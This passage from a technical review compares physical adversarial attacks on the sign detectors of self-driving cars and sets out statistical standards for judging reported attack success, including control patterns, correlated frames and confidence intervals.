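| Attack | Frames hidden, known model | Frames hidden, other models | Estimated approaches hidden, known model | Estimated approaches hidden, other models | Successful runs on cars |
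|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 42.6% | 6.6% | 14.5% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB | 87.1% | 38.9% | 45.1% | 12.4% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE | 47.5% | 35.7% | 5.2% | 11.0% | 0 of 30 |

An attack with a high average success rate over frames can still fail overall if it rarely works at some distances. RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m, which gives a car that tracks detections across frames plenty of time to recover. For RP2 and FTE, the estimates are lower on the model the attacker knows than on the unknown ones. How evenly an attack works as the car approaches can therefore matter more than whether the attacker knows the model.

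The formula treats success in one stretch as independent of success in the next. The same sign in the same light will probably succeed or fail together in several stretches, so the formula is likely to underestimate how often hiding attacks succeed and overestimate how often fake signs do.

Memory also doesn't explain part of the result on the cars. One car did not keep signs in memory for the 20 seconds or more that the researchers tested, yet all six combinations failed against its stop-sign reader. The two successful combinations were against a car that did keep signs in memory. Something else must have protected the first car, perhaps its model or its camera.

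What protects a car from attacks that hide signs also makes it more vulnerable to fake signs. On the known model, SIB's hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames as its fake sign did. But over a whole approach, the estimated success rates are 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for the fake sign, and on unknown models they are 12.4% and 64.2%. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the four cars, so the low overall success rate on those cars does not measure their vulnerability to fake signs.

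### How to judge a reported success

A useful physical test compares the adversarial pattern with clean objects, to measure how often the model fails anyway, and with an unoptimised pattern of the same size, to measure how much of the effect comes from covering the surface. The second control matters most for attacks that hide an object, because a random patch can also hide it but will rarely make the model predict one chosen wrong class. None of the four current or recently reused tests in this table includes a printed, unoptimised pattern of the same size.

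| Test | Physical objects | Compared with | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 3 real cars, 5,783 frames with patches | The same cars without patches, 1,568 frames | Two sites, sun and shade, parked and moving |
| *AdvScene*, photographs | 7 objects, about 305 photographs each | Clean scenes and matching renderings | Several distances and angles |
| Wang and colleagues | 12 altered signs, 4 production cars, 3 runs each | Clean signs | Bright sun, 5 mph |
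| Liu and colleagues | One 1:18 model car | The same model without camouflage | Several distances, angles and settings |

Large numbers of frames can give false confidence. If a test makes several passes with k frames in each, and frames within a pass have a correlation of r, then n frames carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent photographs. Ten passes of 100 frames with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 20 photographs. For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is then about 22 points, instead of the 3 points that a thousand independent photographs would give. Several prints of the same pattern matter for a similar reason, because a thousand pictures of one sheet reveal nothing about variation between prints.

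When an attack fails, its measured success rate also needs a confidence interval. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%, an experimenter needs 59 independent failures and no successes, nearly three times as many failures as Shrestha and colleagues had in their printed test.

An attack should be tested under the conditions in which it is claimed to work, since a result at one distance and in one light may not hold at others. Listing results by angle and distance is more informative than giving a single average. The test should include at least one camera that was not used to optimise the patch, because the same patch can work much better with one camera than with another. If the attack targets a product, the test should measure success over whole encounters, such as a drive past a sign, as well as in single frames.

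"Physical" also covers quite different experiments. The large-scale results in *AdvScene* come from renderings of real scenes, and most of those from Liu and colleagues come from the CARLA driving simulator. A scale model test uses a real camera and real ink, but it changes the depth of field and the size of the printed dots relative to the car, so it cannot fully replace a test with a full-size car on a road.
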